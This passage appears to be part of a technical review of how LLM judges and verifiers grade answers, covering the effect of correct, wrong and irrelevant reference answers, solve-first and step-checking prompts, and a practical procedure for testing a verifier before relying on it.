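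Part of the effect may have a simpler cause, which is text matching. Some pairs include the judge's own response, and the judge's own reference is then apparently the same text, so the judge can match the two without comparing answers. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges were lenient towards their own wrong responses with every kind of reference, and particularly so when given their own reference or no reference.

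Comparing responses with the reference can't explain all of the results on unsolved questions. When the reference is wrong, the correct response can't match it, so a judge that only compares answers should choose the wrong response or guess. Its kappa should be zero or negative, but all five judges scored slightly above zero. They may have detected errors in the responses without using the reference. Alternatively, some of the references may have been partly right, because the human graders marked strictly.

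A human reference removed most of the difference between solved and unsolved questions, and it mattered more than the choice of judge. In single grading, Qwen 2.5 7B had a kappa of 0.63 with human references, while the much stronger GPT-4o had 0.48 without them.

Comparing a long answer with a correct reference can still be difficult. Even with a human reference, Yi's kappa was 0.41 on questions it had not solved, and all five judges agreed less with the graders on unsolved questions than on solved ones. Simple text comparison did worse than any of the judges. The best such method, which picks the response whose embedding is closest to the reference, had a pairwise kappa of 0.38, compared with 0.50 for Yi over all questions.

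### Wrong references and irrelevant ones

One of the finance questions asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts for 2023. The payments total $21,000, so the annual expense is $10,500. The lease covers nine months of 2023, so the expense for that year is $7,875. The company has paid $3,000, so it must record the remaining $4,875 as owed.

Suppose an edited reference doesn't account for the lease beginning in April, so it charges the full $10,500 to 2023 and arrives at $7,500 owed. A judge that follows this reference rejects every correct response, because none ends in $7,500. It also rejects most wrong responses, since few will have made the same mistake. This example is invented, but Krumdick and colleagues found that judges given wrong references likewise rejected very many correct responses and accepted few wrong ones.

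The next table compares the kinds of reference on the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly. It includes references that GPT-4o wrote and people confirmed to be correct. The two right-hand columns split the results by whether the judge had solved the question itself. Margins of error range from 0.06 to 0.10.

| Reference | Kappa, overall | Judge had solved it | Judge had not solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
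| Human | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, checked | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

On questions the judge had solved, a wrong reference cut kappa from 0.56 to 0.22. On questions it had not solved, where kappa was already 0.22, a wrong reference made almost no difference. This is expected if the judge uses the reference in place of its own answer, because a wrong reference then replaces a right answer only on questions the judge had solved.

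Random references did far less harm overall. A reference about bond prices can't be usefully compared with a response about a telephone lease, so the judge presumably ignores it and grades as it would without one. A wrong reference is harmful because it looks relevant. It has the style and most of the content of a correct answer, and the prompt describes it as always correct. Random references may still have done some harm. On unsolved questions, kappa was 0.09 with them and 0.22 without any reference, though the margins of error overlap.

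The judges did not always follow wrong references. GPT-4o sometimes identified the error and graded the response correctly. In one case, the edited reference had swapped the definitions of annuities and individual retirement accounts. GPT-4o pointed out the discrepancy and marked Phi-4's response as correct. Krumdick and colleagues saw this several times, but only from GPT-4o. They attributed most of the other acceptances they examined to plain error.

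The kappa of 0.21 suggests that judges accepted quite a few correct responses despite the reference. If we assume that 70% of the responses were correct and that the judges never accepted a wrong one, they would have to accept about 31% of the correct ones to reach that kappa. If they accepted some wrong responses too, that share would have to be higher. Some of these acceptances could come from careless comparison, since an edited reference agrees with a correct response on many details.

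### Checked answers from a model

The checked GPT-4o references did almost as well as the human ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a reference needs to be correct and that who wrote it matters much less. Using checked GPT-4o references could save much of the hour that each finance question took.

The saving applies only where the model's answer is right. GPT-4o failed about 30% of the questions, and someone still has to write or correct a reference for those. They are also likely to be the harder questions, where judges most need a reference. A person checking a fluent model answer may also miss the same subtle mistake a verifier would.

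References can help even when a question has no single right answer. *References Improve LLM Alignment* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B with verdicts from judges that were given a reference response. On average, these models scored 5.3 points higher on AlpacaEval and 3.6 points higher on Arena-Hard than models trained with verdicts from judges without references. Both benchmarks measure which response a judge prefers, so the gains are weak evidence of whether the judges became better at finding errors.

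### References that contradict what the judge knows

When a reference answer is wrong and a judge model has the correct knowledge, the instruction to grade by the reference conflicts with that knowledge. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such conflicts using factual questions from NQ-Open, PopQA, SciQ (school science) and FreshQA (which includes facts that change over time).

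For the question of who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, the original reference is Gianluigi Buffon. A random swap replaces it with another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 supplies a believable wrong answer, such as Jens Lehmann. Lee and colleagues kept only swapped references that none of their judges considered correct.

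Each question also has two candidate answers, written as full sentences, one stating the original answer and the other the swapped one. Each judge graded both candidates against both references, giving four verdicts per question. The right verdict depends only on whether the candidate matches the reference, so a candidate that names Lehmann is correct when the reference is Lehmann.

The thirteen judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, three Llama models and seven Qwen models. They graded with a widely used prompt from OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, which asks for a single letter without explanation. GPT-5 and the "thinking" versions of Qwen3 reason before they output the letter. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some judges lost when the swapped reference replaced the original. Their accuracy was always above 91% with the original references.

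| Judge | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 11.0 | 41.1 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4 | 3.5 | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.9 | 5.8 | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 14.6 | 1.9 | 40.0 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 7.2 | 2.1 | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

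Lee and colleagues conclude that all the judges are vulnerable and that greater capacity doesn't help. Their results support this for models that answer immediately, whose larger versions were often no better than smaller ones. They don't support it for GPT-5, the newest model in the study (released in August 2025), which lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B also lost far less than the ordinary version. The problem seems to be much smaller in strong judges that reason before answering.

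Random swaps did more harm than plausible ones, although Krumdick and colleagues had found random references fairly harmless. The results are compatible because the two studies score the same behaviour in opposite ways. A judge that ignores an absurd reference and relies on its own knowledge loses little in Krumdick and colleagues' test, where human experts supply the true labels. In the swapped-reference test, the absurd reference defines the right verdict, so ignoring it counts as an error.

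### Which verdicts went wrong

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a judge followed its own knowledge, so the next table gives the share of candidates that four judges accepted on NQ-Open with random swaps. Its second and third columns show what a judge would do if it followed only the reference, or only its own knowledge of the true answer.

| Reference and candidate | Follows reference | Follows own knowledge | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-30B, thinking | GPT-5 |
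|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reference, true candidate | accepts | accepts | 94.5% | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| True reference, false candidate | rejects | rejects | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| False reference, true candidate | rejects | accepts | 8.3% | 11.3% | 16.4% | 7.4% |
| False reference, false candidate that matches it | accepts | rejects | 26.8% | 50.6% | 98.2% | 98.7% |

When the reference was false, GPT-4o rejected most true answers because they didn't match the reference, and most false answers even though they matched it. If every verdict followed either the reference or GPT-4o's own knowledge, GPT-4o would accept exactly one of the two candidate answers to each question. The acceptance rates for true and false answers would then add up to 100%, but they add up to only 35%.

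A judge that believes some third answer would also reject both candidates, but this can't explain the whole shortfall. When asked the NQ-Open questions directly, GPT-4o disagreed with the original reference 327 times out of 1,000. On SciQ it did so only 96 times, but its two acceptance rates there were still just 14.5% and 14.0%. A better description is that GPT-4o checks a candidate against both the reference and its own belief, and accepts it only if it finds no conflict with either.

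GPT-5 and the thinking version of Qwen3-30B, by contrast, accepted nearly all the false candidates that matched the reference, as the instructions required. Most of their remaining errors were accepting true answers that contradicted a false reference. Those verdicts would be right in real grading, where a false reference is usually a mistake in the dataset.

A true reference can largely replace the judge's own answer. If GPT-4o had kept to its own answers on NQ-Open, it would have rejected true candidates on about 33% of the questions, but it rejected only 5.5%. GPT-5 disagreed with the original references on 35% of the questions but rejected only 0.3% of the true candidates. Some of these disagreements are probably over wording or involve questions with more than one acceptable answer, but judges evidently defer to a true reference much more readily than to a false one.

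This suggests that a verifier's resistance depends more on whether it recognises the reference as false than on whether it would have given a different answer. Davidson and colleagues found that models can sometimes confirm facts they can't recall, so a true reference may look right to a verifier that had answered differently.

Another of Lee and colleagues' tests supports the same conclusion. They took questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference and made the judge's answer the new reference. Accuracy was nearly the same with either reference. They take this as evidence that the failures come from conflict with the judge's knowledge, since swapping in an answer the judge believed did no harm. But the original references also conflicted with the judge's answers, so if any conflict were enough to cause failures, accuracy should have been lower with the originals.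 It may not have been lower because a judge that answers wrongly holds its answer only weakly.

The strength of the judge's knowledge also mattered in other comparisons. Judges lost more accuracy when the swapped reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. Most models have enough information about Dwayne Johnson to confidently rule him out as the actor who played the Elephant Man, but they can't rule out an obscure person as confidently. On FreshQA, judges followed swapped references more readily for facts that change quickly than for facts that never change.

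Judges may defer even more when they have little knowledge of their own to check the prompt against. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges checked whether answers cited documents that newer ones had replaced. Judges that received an amendment record, which lists the replacements, deferred to it. The paper doesn't claim that judges do this in general, and its results don't show why these judges did. This deference is a problem when the record is incomplete, because the judge may not look for replacements missing from it.

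These are mostly short factual questions, which a model can answer from memory in a single step. A judge that outputs only a letter has no chance to work through a difficult mathematics problem, so it may have no answer of its own to compare with a wrong reference. Judges could therefore be less likely to resist wrong references in mathematics, unless they reason at length.

### Telling the judge to follow the reference

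Lee and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o follow the swapped references by changing the prompt. In their "direct" prompt, they told the judge that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and not to override the reference with outside knowledge or personal beliefs. They also tried adding examples of swapped references, asking for reasoning before the verdict, and taking a majority vote over several reasoned verdicts. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy GPT-4o lost.

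| Prompt | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Direct | 22.5 | 11.2 | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Examples | 33.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Reasoning | 40.3 | 8.1 | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Reasoning with majority vote | 42.7 | 7.1 | 65.4 | 11.8 |

The explicit prohibition helped most with random swaps, but GPT-4o still lost 22.5 points on NQ-Open and 34.1 on SciQ. Reasoning helped with plausible swaps on all four datasets, but it worsened results with random swaps on three, including the two in the table.

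To find out why, Lee and colleagues read 50 explanations from cases where GPT-4o had graded correctly without reasoning and wrongly with it. In all 50, GPT-4o openly overrode the reference. One question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the swapped reference and the candidate answer both say Bing Russell. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect and the answer should be Shere Khan, and rejected the candidate answer.

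In these cases, the judge gives its own answer in its explanation and bases its verdict on that answer, even though the reference differs. The cases show that a judge with a reference in the prompt can still solve the question itself and compare the candidate with its own answer. They don't show how often reasoning leads a judge to override the reference, because Lee and colleagues chose them for having verdicts that had changed for the worse.

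### When overruling a reference pays

Overruling the reference helps when only the judge is right and does harm when only the reference is right. Suppose the reference is right on 95% of problems, the judge would solve 80% of them, and their errors are independent. Then only the reference is right on 19% of problems and only the judge is right on 4%, so a judge that always preferred its own answer would do much more harm than good.

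When the references are poor, a judge can gain more than it loses by overruling them. If 62.5% of the references are right and the judge solves 85% of the problems, which is roughly the case for Llama 3.3 70B with GPT-4's original MT-Bench references, only the reference is right on about 9% of problems and only the judge on about 32%. Always overruling the reference helps whenever the judge is right more often than the reference, whether or not their errors are independent. A judge that overrules only when it is sure, as GPT-4o may have done in the annuity example, can benefit from overruling even when the references are fairly good.

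Such conflicts seem to be uncommon with ordinary references. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash graded answers by Olmo2-13B against a reference, and a manual check of 30 verdicts found one error. The judge had ignored the reference and accepted an answer based on its own knowledge. This was arguably reasonable, because the question, "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", was ambiguous. The reference concerned the actress in the 2003 film, while the answer correctly stated that the boy and girl characters have no names. One error in 30 is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from under 1% to about 17%.

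Some 2026 grading prompts leave the judge no such discretion. Lee and colleagues' direct prompt is one, and the judge prompt in *ToolFailBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models use tools, is another. The *ToolFailBench* prompt requires the judge to assess correctness on control tasks only against the supplied criteria. This rule makes sense when the reference defines what counts as correct, or when people have checked it carefully. It also makes verdicts easier to reproduce, because they depend less on the particular judge's knowledge. But if the judge follows the rule, any mistake in the reference carries over to the verdict, and nothing in the output reveals it.

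A prompt could instead ask for two outputs, a verdict based on the reference and a separate note if the reference looks wrong. People would then need to check only the references that the judge flagged. This would work poorly if the judge model had also written the references, as GPT-4 did for MT-Bench, because a judge that makes the same mistake again is unlikely to flag it.

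## Prompts and training that change how the verdict is reached

Without a checked reference, a designer can still change the verifier's instructions or train it. The designer can instruct the verifier to commit to its own answer before judging, or to focus on the candidate's steps. The effects of these two kinds of instruction should differ most on problems the verifier can't solve, but few experiments report results on those problems separately.

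### Solving before judging

The simplest solve-first prompt tells the verifier to solve the problem. A stricter one requires it to write out a solution before evaluating. A designer can also get the answer in a separate call and paste it into the grading prompt, as Zheng and colleagues did with GPT-4.

Lin and colleagues tested a method they call self-reference, in which the judge first answers the question in a separate call and its whole response, including the reasoning, becomes the reference. Their ordinary prompt already told the judge to first solve the question independently and compare answers, so the experiment measures what a separately written answer adds to that instruction, not the effect of solving first.

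Self-reference helped a great deal when the judge's own answer was right. On MMLU-Pro questions that the judges had solved, their scores on wrong candidates ranged from 0.46 to 0.75 with the ordinary prompt and from 0.78 to 0.97 with self-reference. A higher score means the judge rejected more wrong candidates.

Self-reference lowered the judges' scores on questions they had not solved. Over all MMLU-Pro questions, it beat the ordinary prompt for judges that could answer more than about half of them. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to vary between datasets, and it is only a rough estimate because it is based on eleven judges.

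The threshold depends on the size of the two effects. Suppose a written answer raises accuracy by g on solved questions and lowers it by l on unsolved ones. It then helps overall if the judge's solving rate p is high enough:

p > l / (g + l)

A threshold of 50% means that the gain and the loss are about equal. This is approximate here because the study compared F1 scores, which don't average the way accuracy does. The threshold would be lower, at about 34%, in Krumdick and colleagues' pairwise test, where GPT-4o's own answer raised its kappa by 0.27 on solved questions and lowered it by 0.14 on unsolved ones.

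### Why a written answer can help or harm

Lin and colleagues illustrate their method with a word problem. Leo has 20 apples, gives half to his sister, buys 12 more and uses 5 in a pie, so he has 17 left. The candidate solution gives 11. If the judge's prompt contains a worked solution ending in 17, the mismatch is obvious. Without one, the judge has to find the faulty step or complete its own solution, and it may accept the candidate solution if it does neither.

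Suppose the judge left out the pie when it worked alone, so its written answer is 22. A correct candidate subtracts 5 from 22 and gets 17. Without a reference, the judge might check that subtraction against the question and find that it belongs there. With its own solution as a reference, the judge compares the candidate with a complete solution that ends in 22, so the correct candidate looks wrong.

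An error in the written answer also affects every candidate graded against it. In this study, each judge graded three generators' responses to the same question against the same reference answer. One mistake could therefore cause three false rejections, whereas a judge that solved the problem again for each response might get it right at least once.

Zhou and colleagues tried the stricter kind of prompt, which requires the verifier to write a solution in the grading call. Their solve-then-verify prompt instructs the verifier to give its own final answer before evaluating the candidate and to refer to its own solution during the evaluation. The candidate is already in the prompt, so it can still influence the verifier's solution.

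Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics solutions by all 15 generators with a prompt that had it solve each problem first. The trends described earlier held, with the verifier accepting more of the correct solutions on easier problems and rejecting fewer of the wrong ones from stronger generators. The comparison covers only these trends, not the acceptance and rejection rates themselves, so it doesn't show whether solving first made the verdicts more accurate.

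The second trend suggests that the candidate still influenced the verdict even though Qwen2.5-72B had to write its own solution, unless stronger generators shared many more errors with it. The same kind of requirement had a large effect on easier, grade-school problems. Qwen3-4B accepted almost no wrong candidates when Chenyu Zhou made it write down its own answer first.

### Checking the steps

Prompting a verifier to check individual steps is meant to make its verdict depend less on its own answer. Zhou and colleagues also tested a short prompt that tells the verifier to act as a mathematics teacher and grade the solution step by step. The prompt doesn't ask for a separate solution, yet Qwen2.5-72B showed the same two trends as before. These trends don't prove that the verifier was still solving the problems, because steps in hard problems are also harder to check.

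*AgentV-RL*, from April 2026, goes further by dividing verification into stages. In the planning stage, the verifier lists what it needs to check, but the prompt forbids it to calculate anything or decide whether the solution is correct. It then works through the list and can run up to three short Python programs per check. Finally, it reviews its findings and gives a verdict, which must be "false" if any step contains an error.

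The verifier checks the solution twice. The forward check starts from the problem and tests whether each step is enough to justify the next. The backward check starts from the final answer and works out what would have to be true for that answer to hold. In the primes problem, a forward check might find no error in a solution that counts only pairs of odd primes, but a backward check might test whether an even sum requires two odd numbers, which would expose the missing pair of 2s.

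To test the method, the researchers had Qwen2.5-7B write 128 solutions to each problem. The verifier, a trained version of Qwen3-4B, scored each solution by the probability it gave to "true", averaged over the two checks. The system submitted the highest-scoring solution. The table shows the percentage of problems for which that solution was correct. Gaokao2023 contains questions from Chinese university entrance exams.

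| Verifier | MATH500 | Gaokao2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary single check | 72.4 | 51.9 |
| Forward and backward checks, no Python | 77.4 | 55.1 |
| Forward and backward checks with Python | 79.0 | 57.4 |

The full method clearly improves selection on these two benchmarks. On easier GSM8K problems, it gained only about one point over the single check, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a reward model that scores individual steps, did better (95.4% against 93.3%).

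The reason the method works is much less clear. The single-check prompt also told the verifier to inspect the given solution and not to write a full new one when the reasoning was wrong. Because both sides of the comparison used some form of step inspection, the gain can't measure the advantage of inspecting over solving.

The two checks also used an average of 8,349 tokens, compared with 2,560 for the single one. In the ablations, forward and backward checks each did well alone, and the combination did best. But averaging any two checks might help, even if both run forwards. Accuracy also rose when the researchers averaged more checks of the same solution. A fairer test of the backward check would compare one forward and one backward check with two forward checks.

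Python can also make it easier for a verifier to solve the problem itself. In the primes problem, a verifier could write a short loop over all 36 pairs, count 26 even sums and reject any candidate that doesn't end in 13/18. That would be solve-and-match with a more reliable solver. Verifiers ran an average of 1.60 programs when their verdicts were right and 1.34 when they were wrong, but these counts don't show whether the programs checked a step or solved the whole problem.

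### Trying to refute the answer

A verifier can also look for evidence against an answer without having the steps that led to it. *ODSA* (Meng and Zhang, 2026) uses one model to coordinate separate calls to itself. Some calls solve the problem, others compare the solutions, and a final call checks the coordinator's proposed answer.

The prompt instructs the checker to assume the answer is wrong and look for the reason by substituting the answer into the problem's conditions, trying to build a counterexample, and testing boundary cases. Where such a test exists, as with the cubic equation discussed earlier, it can correct a verifier that would otherwise rely on its own mistaken solution.

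But the prompt still relies on the verifier's own answer. If every attempt at refutation fails, the verifier must solve the problem itself to confirm the result. If it refutes the answer, it must supply a corrected one. On short-answer questions, it never sees the candidate's reasoning, so it can't inspect the steps. Many of these questions also give it no way to check the answer by substitution, so it probably has to solve them and compare answers.

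Meng and Zhang tested the system with and without its checker on 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very difficult questions written by experts. Each figure is the average percentage correct over three runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Model | With the checker | Without the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.7 ± 2.3 | 64.0 ± 8.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.0 ± 3.5 | 46.0 ± 5.3 |
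| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75.3 ± 2.3 | 72.0 ± 5.3 |

The differences are about two questions out of 50 and go in both directions, so the checker may help a little or not at all. The experiment also removes the whole checking step, so it doesn't test whether trying to refute an answer works better than asking if it is correct. Testing that would require running the same system with other checker prompts, ideally including one without the final instruction to solve.

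### Longer reasoning and trained verifiers

Longer reasoning or training could make a verifier less dependent on its own answer, or it could simply make that answer right more often. Either change could raise overall accuracy, so a gain in accuracy doesn't show which one occurred. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct candidates on problems it can solve and 30% on the rest. If the share of problems it can solve rises from 60% to 80%, its overall TPR rises from 0.69 to 0.82, even though it is no better at judging candidates on the problems it still can't solve. If it had become less dependent on its own answer, its TPR on those problems would be above 30%.

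The results for the two Qwen3 thinking models in Zhou and colleagues' study don't settle the matter, because they aren't split this way. These models rejected more wrong solutions as problems got easier, unlike verifiers that reasoned briefly. Part of that trend could come from the scoring. When a verifier ran out of tokens or gave an invalid verdict, Zhou and colleagues counted the result as half an acceptance and half a rejection. Models that reason at length are more likely to run out of tokens on hard problems, which would pull both TPR and TNR towards 0.5 on those problems.

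Training in *AgentV-RL* doesn't specifically discourage solve-and-match either. *AgentV-RL* first trained the verifier on 15,000 checks that had reached the right verdict, then used reinforcement learning on another 50,000 examples, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. A verifier that solves the problem correctly and compares answers earns the same reward as one that finds the faulty step.

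Much of the method's gain probably came from this training. Without it, the staged procedure scored up to 2.6 points higher than the ordinary check on Gaokao2023, while the trained version gained 5.5 points when choosing among 128 solutions.

The reinforcement learning may not correct the cases where the verifier's dependence on its own answer does the most harm. For each candidate, the verifier made eight attempts at a verdict, and the researchers discarded the candidate if all eight earned the same reward. If a verifier always reaches the same wrong answer and therefore always rejects a correct candidate, it learns nothing from that case. Rewarding the verifier for locating the first faulty step would more directly train it to check the candidate's reasoning, but this would require labels for individual steps.

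*AgentV-RL* doesn't report results separately for problems that Qwen3-4B could and could not solve. The trained verifier may have become better at checking solutions, better at solving problems, or both.

### Exchanges between a generator and a verifier

In ordinary verification, the generator doesn't get to answer the verifier's objection. Letting it answer could help when the objection comes from the verifier's own mistake. In the triangle problem, a verifier that miscalculates the area as 0 rejects the correct answer, 3. If it has to state its objection, the generator can reply that the second term is −1 × (3 − 0) = −3, not +3. The verifier then only has to check one multiplication instead of solving the whole problem again. However, a generator can also argue convincingly for a wrong answer.

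*AgentV-RL* tested a simple exchange between a verifier and a generator, Qwen2.5-7B. The system accepts a solution only if it passes both the forward and backward checks. Otherwise, the verifier suggests changes and the generator revises its solution.

On Gaokao2023, one round of feedback from the untrained Qwen3-4B raised the generator's accuracy from about 37% to 65%, while one round from the trained verifier raised it to 76%. Two more rounds with the trained verifier added less than one percentage point. The 37% is calculated from the published rates of wrong answers that became right and right answers that became wrong. On MATH500, the same calculation gives a starting accuracy of 43% for the trained verifier and 47% for the others, although the paper says that all of them received the same initial solutions.

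Such a large jump suggests that some of the feedback contained the verifier's own solution, which the generator could adopt. Adopting it is useful if the verifier is right, but it means the experiment partly measures how well the verifier solves the problems. Removing final answers from the feedback would show how much the criticism of the steps contributes.

Requiring two approvals makes the verifier stricter, but the same model performs both checks. If it makes the same mistake in both, the second check adds no protection, as with a panel of judges that share errors.

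Meng and Zhang's results show that a model can do worse after criticising its own draft. In Self-Refine, one of their baselines, a model writes a draft, criticises it and answers again. A single round lowered accuracy in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on HLE, for example, fell from 45.3% to 39.3%.

Their own system also uses one model throughout, but it doesn't let the checker overrule the others. If the checker disputes an answer, the checker's replacement answer joins the list of candidates. The coordinator's prompt describes the dispute as a rival opinion to test, never as proof, and recommends using another model call to compare both sides. The coordinator can propose an answer at most five times, and the fifth proposal becomes final without a check.

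The checker supplied only 0.7% to 12.0% of final answers, depending on the model, which limits both the damage from its mistakes and the benefit of its corrections. When at least one candidate was right, the system returned a right answer about 81% of the time. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, that rate and the overall accuracy imply that a right answer was available on about 92% of the questions, so on about 17% of the questions the system had a right answer but did not return it. In each of those cases, the checker had approved a wrong answer or the coordinator had used up its proposals.

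### A practical check before relying on a verifier

Anyone planning to use a verifier can measure how much its verdicts depend on its own answer by testing it on a modest set of problems with known answers. The problems should resemble those it will be used on, and the candidate solutions should come from the generators whose work it will judge. Each problem needs at least one correct and one wrong candidate, so that differences between problems aren't mistaken for skill at judging.

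The verifier first solves every problem in separate calls, without seeing any candidates. Several attempts are better than one, and an attempt that runs out of tokens should count as a failure. The verifier then judges the candidates with the prompt and token limit it will have in practice. The table shows possible results, with invented counts, for 200 problems that each have one correct and one wrong candidate.

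| Problems | Correct candidates accepted | Wrong candidates rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 156 (78%) | 150 (75%) | 0.77 |
| 150 solved | 141 (94%) | 120 (80%) | 0.87 |
| 50 unsolved | 15 (30%) | 30 (60%) | 0.45 |

This verifier does worse than random guessing on unsolved problems, even though its overall score of 0.77 looks usable. With only fifty problems, the 30% figure is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval of about 17% to 43%. Adding new problems narrows that interval more than adding candidates for the same problems.

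It also helps to count how many of the accepted wrong candidates have the same wrong answer as the verifier. If most do, a verifier that makes different errors may catch them. Otherwise, the verifier is probably missing errors in the steps or accepting by default, and having it write its own answer first may help on problems it can solve.

A labelled sample can also help users choose between verifiers. Zhou and colleagues measured balanced accuracy on half of their mathematics problems and used it to choose between GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B for the other half. On the hardest problems, GPT-4o's lead was small in both halves, so the cheaper model was better value. On somewhat easier problems, GPT-4o led clearly in both halves.

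The most reliable remedy for the unsolved problems is a reference that someone has checked. In the example, people would need to write or correct 50 references instead of 200. If the verifier then accepted 48 of the 50 correct candidates and rejected 47 of the 50 wrong ones, its balanced accuracy over all 200 problems would rise from 0.77 to 0.89. The references should go through the same test, because a verifier can still misread or overrule them.

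New problems have no known answers, so users need another way to find the ones that the verifier probably can't solve. One option is to see whether its separate attempts agree. Zhou and colleagues used a measure of this kind to estimate difficulty without labels:

difficulty = −(Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log K

K is the number of attempts and pⱼ is the share that gave answer j. If eight attempts produce one answer five times, another twice and a third once, the difficulty is 0.43. It is 0 if all eight agree and 1 if all eight differ. The researchers used eight solutions by Qwen2.5-3B for every problem, but a user checking a particular verifier should use that verifier's own attempts.

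Problems with high scores are the first to send to a person for a reference. However, a problem also scores 0 when the verifier gives the same wrong answer eight times, so people should check a random sample of the low-scoring problems too.
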